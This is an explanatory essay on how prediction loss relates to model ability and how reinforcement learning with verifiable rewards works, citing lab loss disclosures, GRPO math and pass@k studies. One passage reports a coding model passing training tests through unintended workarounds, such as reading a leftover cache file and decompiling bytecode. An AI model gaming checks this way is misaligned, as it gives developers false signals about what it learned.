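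A fall in the average loss doesn't show what a model has learned, because predicting style slightly better on every token can lower it as much as far better reasoning on a few. Some valuable abilities may barely affect the average. For example, a gain of 2 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers it by only 0.0002 nats. If the gap between two models' losses varied by about half a nat from token to token, measuring the average gap to within 0.0001 nats would take about 25 million test tokens, even if the tokens were independent.

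Small drops in loss can also bring large gains on long tasks without any new ability, because errors compound. A model that makes a fatal mistake on one token in 500 completes a 1,000-token task 14% of the time. If it halves its error rate, it succeeds 37% of the time. The probability it gives to an acceptable token rises only from 0.998 to 0.999, which lowers the loss by about 0.001 nats per token. The effect is smaller for a model that can notice and correct its mistakes. A jump in benchmark scores after a small drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that the drop came from deeper inference.

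### How long could a model pass for human?

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to quantify the link between loss and ability. They started from the fact that the reducible loss is the divergence KL(p‖q) between human text and the model's predictions. This divergence also determines how quickly a judge can tell the model's text from human text.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows both distributions and reads a text that a person wrote. Each token y multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by p(y)/q(y). The logarithm of that ratio averages KL(p‖q), so the evidence grows by the reducible loss with every token. A judge who starts with even odds and stops at 9 to 1 needs ln 9, or about 2.2 nats of evidence. Real judges notice much less than ideal ones, which the method represents with a slowdown factor, s:

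tokens needed ≈ s × ln(odds) / reducible loss per token

Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 nats per token, so an ideal judge needs about 14 tokens. A human judge who is 50 times slower, a number chosen only for illustration, would need about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

By the same formula, a model can pass for human throughout a 10,000-token research paper, with the same judge, only if its reducible loss falls to 50 × 2.2 / 10,000, or 0.011 nats per token. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, reaching that loss would take about 3 million times Chinchilla's computing power under the corrected fit, and more than a billion times under the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published. These estimates differ by a factor of about 400, even though the two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself.

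Epoch AI used this reasoning for its upper estimate of the computing power needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. If nobody can distinguish a model's papers from a scientist's, the model can presumably do at least the paper-writing part of the job. This is an upper estimate because a model might do the work just as well even if readers could tell that a model wrote its papers.

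However, a model whose text is hard to distinguish from human text is not necessarily capable. A capable model may be detectable within a paragraph because it overuses a phrase. Conversely, suppose a model matches human text perfectly except on the one token in 10,000 that requires a hard inference, where its reducible loss is 2 nats. Its average reducible loss is then 0.0002 nats per token, and even an ideal judge would need about 11,000 tokens to distinguish its text from human text. The model could therefore fail at every such inference and still pass for human over the length of a research paper.

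A single slowdown factor also combines errors that human judges detect with different ease. Judges can spot clumsy prose quickly, but a reader who doesn't know how an experiment turned out can't tell that a plausible result is invented. For tokens that need superhuman inference, the judge may lack the ability being tested. The method is therefore unreliable for those tokens, though it does give a small reducible loss a definite meaning.

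### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their losses

Companies rarely disclose the losses of their strongest models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued that AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset, and he proposed loss as a common measure of progress that developers could use to set shared safety limits.

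The post gives the loss (also called log-perplexity) of 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code, held out of training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with two from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column is the exponential of minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

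| Model | Loss in nats per token | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Models that Pachocki expects to bring further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The typical probability of the right token rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot from 2022 and a system that produces groundbreaking mathematics. This is the most striking evidence that small drops in loss go with large gains in ability. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

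A small share of the total loss can also be a large share of the reducible loss, which is what the model had left to learn. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 16% of GPT-4's loss. It is nearly half of the reducible loss if the floor for this code is 0.6 nats, and about a quarter if the floor is 0.3. Different scaling formulas give very different floors for code, so either is possible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the losses began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. It fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before February and has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year since. METR now puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend,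 according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Much of the decline in the slow period came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rest of the period was flatter than the average suggests. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2.

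Anthropic replied with its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stressed that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly higher on general ability than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

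Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not their levels. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

### Loss and general capability scores

Researchers often compare loss with ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen and ECI scores have risen overall, but over shorter periods changes in one have not matched changes in the other.

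Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat at that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes, for instance, that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss but scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but according to oaoage their scores on the company's own index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

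In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index. If each hundredth of a nat brought a fixed gain in ability, the scores should have accelerated sharply.

In a research note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested an explanation for this. Models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. The benchmarks in both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so improving either one raises the score. The balance between the two in OpenAI's models has changed over the years, so scores could rise steadily while the main source of progress moved from one to the other. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its full reports.

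Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 avoids some of this problem, because OpenAI didn't train either as a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was much larger, and its loss is 0.028 nats, or 3%, lower. According to oaoage, it scores 137 on Anthropic's index, ten points higher than GPT-4o. The best ECI scores rise by about 16.6 points a year, so if the two scales are close, ten points is about seven months of progress. This is good evidence that a small drop in loss can bring a real gain without reinforcement learning on reasoning. But it is only one pair of models, and OpenAI may also have improved the rest of its training in the months between them.

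Open models give a larger sample. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected the 19 open reasoning models with a published ECI score and an available base model that he could run. They had between 8 billion and a trillion weights and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model on text from after its training data ended, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

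ECI score = constant + a × loss of base model + b × release date

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal base loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So about half of the progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) happened without any change in loss, and the rest accompanied lower loss.

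This is evidence that loss and ability are connected, even among models that have all had reinforcement learning, but it doesn't prove that lower loss caused the gains. Developers may spend more on later training for their strongest base models, in which case some of the gain associated with lower loss would come from that training. With only 19 models, the estimates are also sensitive to which models are included, and Ivanov found larger changes when he restricted the sample to a single developer.

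### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

The steep part of OpenAI's curve may be evidence about inference, depending on what caused it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits its test set is small.

OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens, a model with equally good predictions would have a loss of 0.94 nats per token instead of 0.91. In that case, unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the figures show, and the flat stretch is partly due to the new tokenizer. The tokenizer change can't explain the steep fall two years later.

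The choice of test text matters more. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it is no more capable in general, and Ord also objects to OpenAI's chart on these grounds. For a similar reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to compare models by loss on a fixed test set. They trained small models on every combination of training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the training text varied, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better methods had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If data also drove much of OpenAI's recent progress, some of the fall in loss may come from training text that more closely resembles the test code.

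Ivanov's results count somewhat against this worry. He measured loss separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measurements agreed closely, and each had about the same relation to ECI scores. But he tested only open models, and OpenAI's test set comes from a single company's codebase, which has its own conventions that a model can learn.

The fall may also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. In gw's view, two years of ordinary research then took effect at once, and more computing hardware was available by that time. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is correct, a return to the slower rate would be unsurprising once the backlog of research runs out.

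None of these explanations shows which tokens improved. The average gives equal weight to every token in the test code, whether it is a variable name, reflects a company's habit of laying out its files, or is a value that follows from a calculation several functions earlier. Suppose one token in fifty needs difficult but human-level reasoning, and the model at 0.76 does 2 nats better on each of them than GPT-4 does. Those tokens would account for 0.04 nats, about a quarter of the drop of 0.15. If one token in 10,000 needs an inference no programmer could make, the same gain on those tokens would account for 0.0002 nats, about a thousandth of the drop and far too little to see on either company's curve.

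## What does reinforcement learning on reasoning reward that prediction does not?

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores far higher on benchmarks than GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, reports that OpenAI built both on the same base model. The difference came from later training, in which o3 learned to reason in writing before answering.

The main method of reinforcement learning on reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model writes attempts at a problem and gets a reward when its answer passes an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes RLVR as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming.

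### From attempts to an update

One round of training on a problem has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. An attempt's advantage measures how far its reward lies above or below that average.
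4. The program then changes the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible attempts of each attempt's probability π times its reward. The slope of π equals π times the slope of log π, so the gradient of this sum is an average over the attempts that the model writes:

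gradient of expected reward = average of [A × Σ ∇ log π(token | problem and earlier tokens)]

The inner sum runs over the tokens in an attempt, and A is the reward minus the average reward. Subtracting the average makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. Pretraining follows the same formula, except that the tokens come from existing text and A is always 1.

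*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network. GRPO also limits how much each update can change a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

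Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped, so training can single out a useful step only when the attempts differ. If all eight attempts begin with the same word, the pushes on that word cancel, because the eight advantages add up to zero. If four attempts, including both successful ones, begin with a substitution and the other four begin with a proof by induction, the net push is about +2.3 on substitution and −2.3 on induction, assuming the attempts are equally long. The model becomes more likely to start with a substitution, although the program checked only the final answers.

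DeepSeekMath trained a model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each. The model's score on the MATH problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Matching the author or getting the answer right

Prediction rewards a model for matching what the author wrote, including errors and habits of style. If 5% of texts containing "17 + 26 =" continue with a wrong sum, a model minimizes its loss by giving wrong sums a total probability of 5%. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it gets the highest reward by always answering 43.

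The wording of an attempt affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, unless developers add other terms to the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for example, describes a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language.

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares the two objectives to two chess systems. One predicts the move a grandmaster would make, and the other explores its own games and chooses moves that win. In the earlier example of three players who each find the best move 40% of the time, the best predictor gives that move 40% probability. A reward for playing the best move would push that probability toward 100%.

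Human text therefore doesn't limit how much reward a model can earn. The developers don't need to know the answer either, as long as a program can check it. A program can check a proposed pair of prime factors by multiplying them, and a piece of software by running tests.

However, training rewards whatever passes the check. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained a model on artificial tasks. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a codebase, and the model has to write it again so that the original tests pass. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of an outside library. These workarounds took skills other than the one the developers meant to train.

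### Problems at the edge of ability

If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the advantages are zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that such a group of attempts contributes no gradient. *DAPO* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results.

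Mixed results become rare on very hard problems. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure:

average attempts needed = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that eight attempts have mixed results | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3 |
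| 25% | 90% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 8% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 1 million |

The same numbers apply to very easy problems, with success and failure exchanged.

When a model rarely produces the right answer, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a much smaller expected gradient toward it than prediction does. Suppose the whole answer is one token, to which the model gives probability p. Under RLVR, the expected reward is p, so the gradient on that token's score is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. If the model is instead trained to predict the same answer in a text, the gradient is 1 − p. When p is 0.001, the gradient is 0.999 under prediction and 0.001 under RLVR. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises the RLVR gradient to about 0.03 when the groups of sampled answers are large.

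Prediction has an advantage on very hard problems whose answers someone has written down, because the text supplies an answer the model would almost never find on its own. A bare answer doesn't show how to reach it, though, so the model may only memorize it. RLVR reinforces a method that led to the answer, but only after the model has found such a method.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had this difficulty with Llama-3.1-8B. The base model solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so they first had to train it on 10,000 correct solutions that a stronger model wrote.

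Developers can give harder problems more attempts, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) does. The paper criticizes DAPO for using the same group size on every problem, because this discards most of the hardest problems and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty.

According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), discarding groups without mixed results also increases the average penalty for a wrong attempt at a hard problem much more than the average reward for a right one. A right attempt at a hard problem is nearly always in a mixed group already, while most wrong attempts are in groups where every attempt failed, which would have had no effect. Discarding these groups therefore does more to teach the model to avoid the wrong answers it has tried than to strengthen the rare right ones.

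As a model improves, problems at the edge of its ability become easy and stop contributing to training. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so the developers selected and created harder ones during the run. They used 25 times as many artificial tasks as they had for the previous version.

RLVR can therefore keep improving a model past human ability only if developers have problems that no person can solve, that the model sometimes solves, and that a program can check. No person can factor a 600-digit number, and a program can check the factors, but the model never finds them, so it gets no reward, even for a partly correct method. Encrypted rock-paper-scissors has the same barrier.

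### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than next-token prediction does for the same computing power. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. For a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, the next token carries about 11 bits on average. Late in pretraining, when the model also uses context well, Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits.

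A program that marks an attempt right or wrong supplies at most one bit, however long the attempt is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length, partly because the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 on each competition problem. This gives

- pretraining: 3 bits per token
- reinforcement learning: 1/10,000 = 0.0001 bits per token
- ratio: 3/0.0001 = 30,000

For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million. Each token also takes more computation in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it before training on it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) estimates that it takes 4/3 to 5/3 as much as an ordinary training token. With equal computation, the ratio for 10,000-token attempts is therefore 40,000 to 50,000.

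A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit per attempt, and it does so only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 25% the result carries 0.81 bits, and at 1% it carries 0.08.

But most of the information in pretraining has nothing to do with reasoning. Ord accepts that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little, while success or failure nearly always matters to the task. The 3 bits also include irreducible loss. The table separates these parts using the corrected Chinchilla fit and the illustrative frequencies of hard tokens from the earlier gradient estimate, assuming that training can remove 2 nats of loss from each hard token.

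| Source of information | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, Ord's figure | 3 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.23 |
| Tokens that need superhuman inference, if 1 in 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| Tokens that need superhuman inference, if 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000003 |
| RLVR, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 0.0001 |
| RLVR, 1 million tokens per attempt | 0.000001 |

If one token in 10,000 needs superhuman inference, pretraining supplies about three times as much information from such tokens as RLVR does from 10,000-token attempts. If only one in a million does, RLVR supplies about 35 times as much information as pretraining does from those tokens. Ord's ratio of 30,000 is therefore weak evidence of which method puts more pressure on a model to develop superhuman inference.

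These comparisons are rough, partly because many RLVR problems are within human ability. Faulty reasoning can also earn a reward, because it sometimes reaches the right answer.

Developers can get more than one bit from an attempt. Ord mentions partial credit, though he doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. Cursor added written feedback for Composer 2.5 because some attempts ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens and the final reward hardly showed where a mistake was. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the training program inserted a list of the available tools just before the mistake. Cursor then trained the model to give the same probabilities without this hint as with it. This trains the model on specific tokens, much as pretraining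 does.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits how broadly models learn more than how deeply. Reinforcement learning made DeepMind's systems far better than people at Go or particular Atari games, but their skill in one game didn't carry over to others. Pretraining covers nearly every subject people write about, so it improves abilities the developers never thought to test.

Some evidence suggests that RLVR's benefits extend beyond the questions used in training. DeepSeekMath used only questions related to two English benchmarks for RLVR, but its model also improved on Chinese benchmarks, rising from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH. However, all of these benchmarks tested mathematics, and the model already knew Chinese.

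### The tokens where attempts diverge

Most tokens in an attempt hardly affect the update because the model was almost certain to write them. The gradient on the chosen token's score is A × (1 − π), where A is the advantage and π is the token's probability, so it is close to zero when π is close to 1. Choices that don't affect the result, such as between "so" and "thus", may get large gradients in single attempts, but these cancel on average, leaving the gradients from uncertain choices that change the chance of success.

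Wang and colleagues measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of Qwen3-8B's predictions for more than a million tokens that it generated while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the tokens and above 0.672 nats at only a fifth. For comparison, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "suppose", "however" and "because". The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas.

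They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with every token contributing to the gradient and once with only the most uncertain 20% in each batch. The scores below are average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem, and the last column covers six mathematics tests, including both years of AIME.

| Model and tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Six-test average |
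|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, all tokens | 33.3% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| 8 billion weights, top 20% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion weights, all tokens | 45.2% | 38.1% | 61.4% |
| 14 billion weights, top 20% | 50.4% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion weights, all tokens | 55.8% | 45.6% | 66.6% |
| 32 billion weights, top 20% | 63.5% | 56.7% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens made the 8-billion-weight model much worse. Training the largest model on the top 20% also gave better results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, even though the training problems were mostly mathematical.

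The formula explains part of this result, since tokens the model was nearly certain to write add little to the gradient. It doesn't explain why leaving them out should help. Wang and colleagues think that doing so keeps the model trying more varied approaches.

The AIME gains are less precise than they look, because each year's competition has only 30 problems and an 11-point gain is about three problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, the 20% version also did better, but both versions scored so low that the researchers found the result less convincing.

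Pretraining and RLVR differ most clearly at uncertain tokens. Pretraining pushes the model toward whichever word the text's author chose, even if another would have served as well, while under RLVR a choice gets a lasting push only if it affects the answer. After RLVR training, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were still the same as in the base model, so the result doesn't mean that the model learns new lines of argument.

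### How much computing power goes into reinforcement learning

The effect of RLVR also depends on how much of it developers do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for all training after pretraining, about 0.2% of the 2.788 million total. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described AI companies' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with spending on pretraining.

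A month later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Neither source gives the exact share of total computing power that went to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that xAI's public statements about training are often vague.

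*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a budget for training after pretraining that was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That proportion is about 50 times the one for DeepSeek-V3 a year earlier. The budget also covers methods other than reinforcement learning.

Cursor gives a much larger figure for Composer 2.5, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It says 85% of the computing power went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The additional training includes more next-token prediction on code-heavy text, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for less than 85%.

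These figures also leave out experiments. At the three companies Epoch AI compared, including OpenAI, final training runs accounted for only a small part of spending on R&D compute.

Even a modest share of a large run's compute is enough for many attempts. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens and then uses 10% as much compute for RLVR. If each RLVR token takes 1.5 times as much compute as a pretraining token, that is enough for a trillion tokens, or 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The results of these attempts supply at most 100 million bits. By the same rough measure as before, tokens that need superhuman inference would supply about 4 billion bits during pretraining if they are one in 10,000, and about 40 million if they are one in a million.

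Researchers disagree about how the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning changes as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning for models of several sizes. With a small budget, putting most of it into pretraining worked best, because reinforcement learning worked poorly on a weakly pretrained model. With larger budgets, the best share for reinforcement learning rose. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which that share rises at first but then falls, and pretraining always gets the most.

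Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that lowering the model's prediction loss before reinforcement learning led to better performance afterward. This fits the arithmetic of mixed groups, which need at least one success. If better prediction raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1%, the model needs about 100 attempts instead of 1,000 to get a success it can learn from.

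## Does reinforcement learning create ability or bring out what pretraining left?

If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has already learned from prediction how to solve it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards attempts that pass an automatic check, might raise that rate to fifty in a hundred. This makes the model far more useful, but its ability to make the difficult inference came mostly from pretraining. Reinforcement learning contributes much more of that ability if the base model would have failed a million times in a row. One way to estimate how much each stage contributed is therefore to give base models many attempts and see what they can solve.

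### Base models with hundreds of attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Each attempt could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
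| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at k = 128. Two RLVR models known for strong AIME results were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at k = 1, but the base models still overtook them as k rose. Only the mathematics tests started from true base models; the starting models in the other tests had already had some training after pretraining.

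On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RLVR model could solve. In separate runs, the success rate on training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On new problems of the same kind, the best of the six trained models had a single-attempt success rate 42.6 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find reasoning it could already produce, but doesn't add fundamentally new reasoning.

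An invented example shows how the curves can cross. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose half the problems in a test are moderately hard and half are very hard. RLVR raises the success rate on the moderately hard problems from 20% to 90%, but lowers it on the very hard ones from 1% to 0.1%.

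| Attempts per problem | Base model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% |
| 128 | 86% | 56% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 82% |

A model that improved on every problem would have a higher pass@k at every k. A crossover therefore proves, apart from sampling error, that training made the model worse at some problems. Training could still have made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, because those gains can be smaller than the losses.

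### Lucky guesses and unlikely steps

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer through faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the RLVR model. Programming tests are very hard to pass by guessing, and the curves crossed there too. Lucky guesses therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole result, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

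The meaning of "could already produce" also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, and Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. They used values of k that are realistic in practice, such as 128 and 1,024. If a base model would find a solution only once in a billion attempts, then for practical purposes it can't produce that solution, and training that raises the probability to one in ten has created a new ability.

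Yue and colleagues' other main evidence is that the base model has low perplexity on the RLVR model's solutions, as low as on the more typical of its own solutions. They tested this on 16 solutions from each model to each of two AIME problems. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each of three crucial tokens a probability of one in a thousand. Together those three add 21 nats of loss, which raises the solution's perplexity by only about 2%, even though the base model would choose all three just once in a billion attempts.

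Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions that a stronger model wrote. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model at every k. In this case, next-token prediction extended what the model could solve, while RLVR did not. But DeepSeek-R1 learned its way of reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, so both methods contributed to the improvement.

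### Longer training

The RLVR runs in this comparison were small. For one programming test, the model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let an RLVR model overtake its base model at high k.

ProRL (2025), from NVIDIA, is the best-known case for longer training. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), which reviews the dispute, the ProRL team argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

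Running the same training setup for longer isn't enough, however. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, describes a run in which performance on programming contest problems suddenly collapsed. In other runs, progress stopped as the model abruptly moved away from the reference model, an earlier version of the model that training penalizes it for moving away from. The researchers fixed this by replacing the reference model with a newer version and clearing the optimizer's record of past gradients. Because the penalty is then measured from the newer version, training can move the model further from the base model. A short run with a fixed reference model may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can add.

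### Gains and losses on different problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. The researchers took the problems a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts and retested it on them after each pass through the training data. RLVR made some of them solvable, but a growing number of other problems became unsolvable. If a model starts solving 8 problems in a hundred and stops solving 12 others, its pass@256 falls by 4 points.

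Chance could account for some of this movement. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem may look newly solvable in the next test even if the model hasn't changed.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, then trained a separate model on each group. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on easier groups could lower it, and the drop tended to be larger when the success rate was higher. Standard GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail. The gains must therefore have come from later successes on the same problems or from an update rule that can learn even when every attempt fails.

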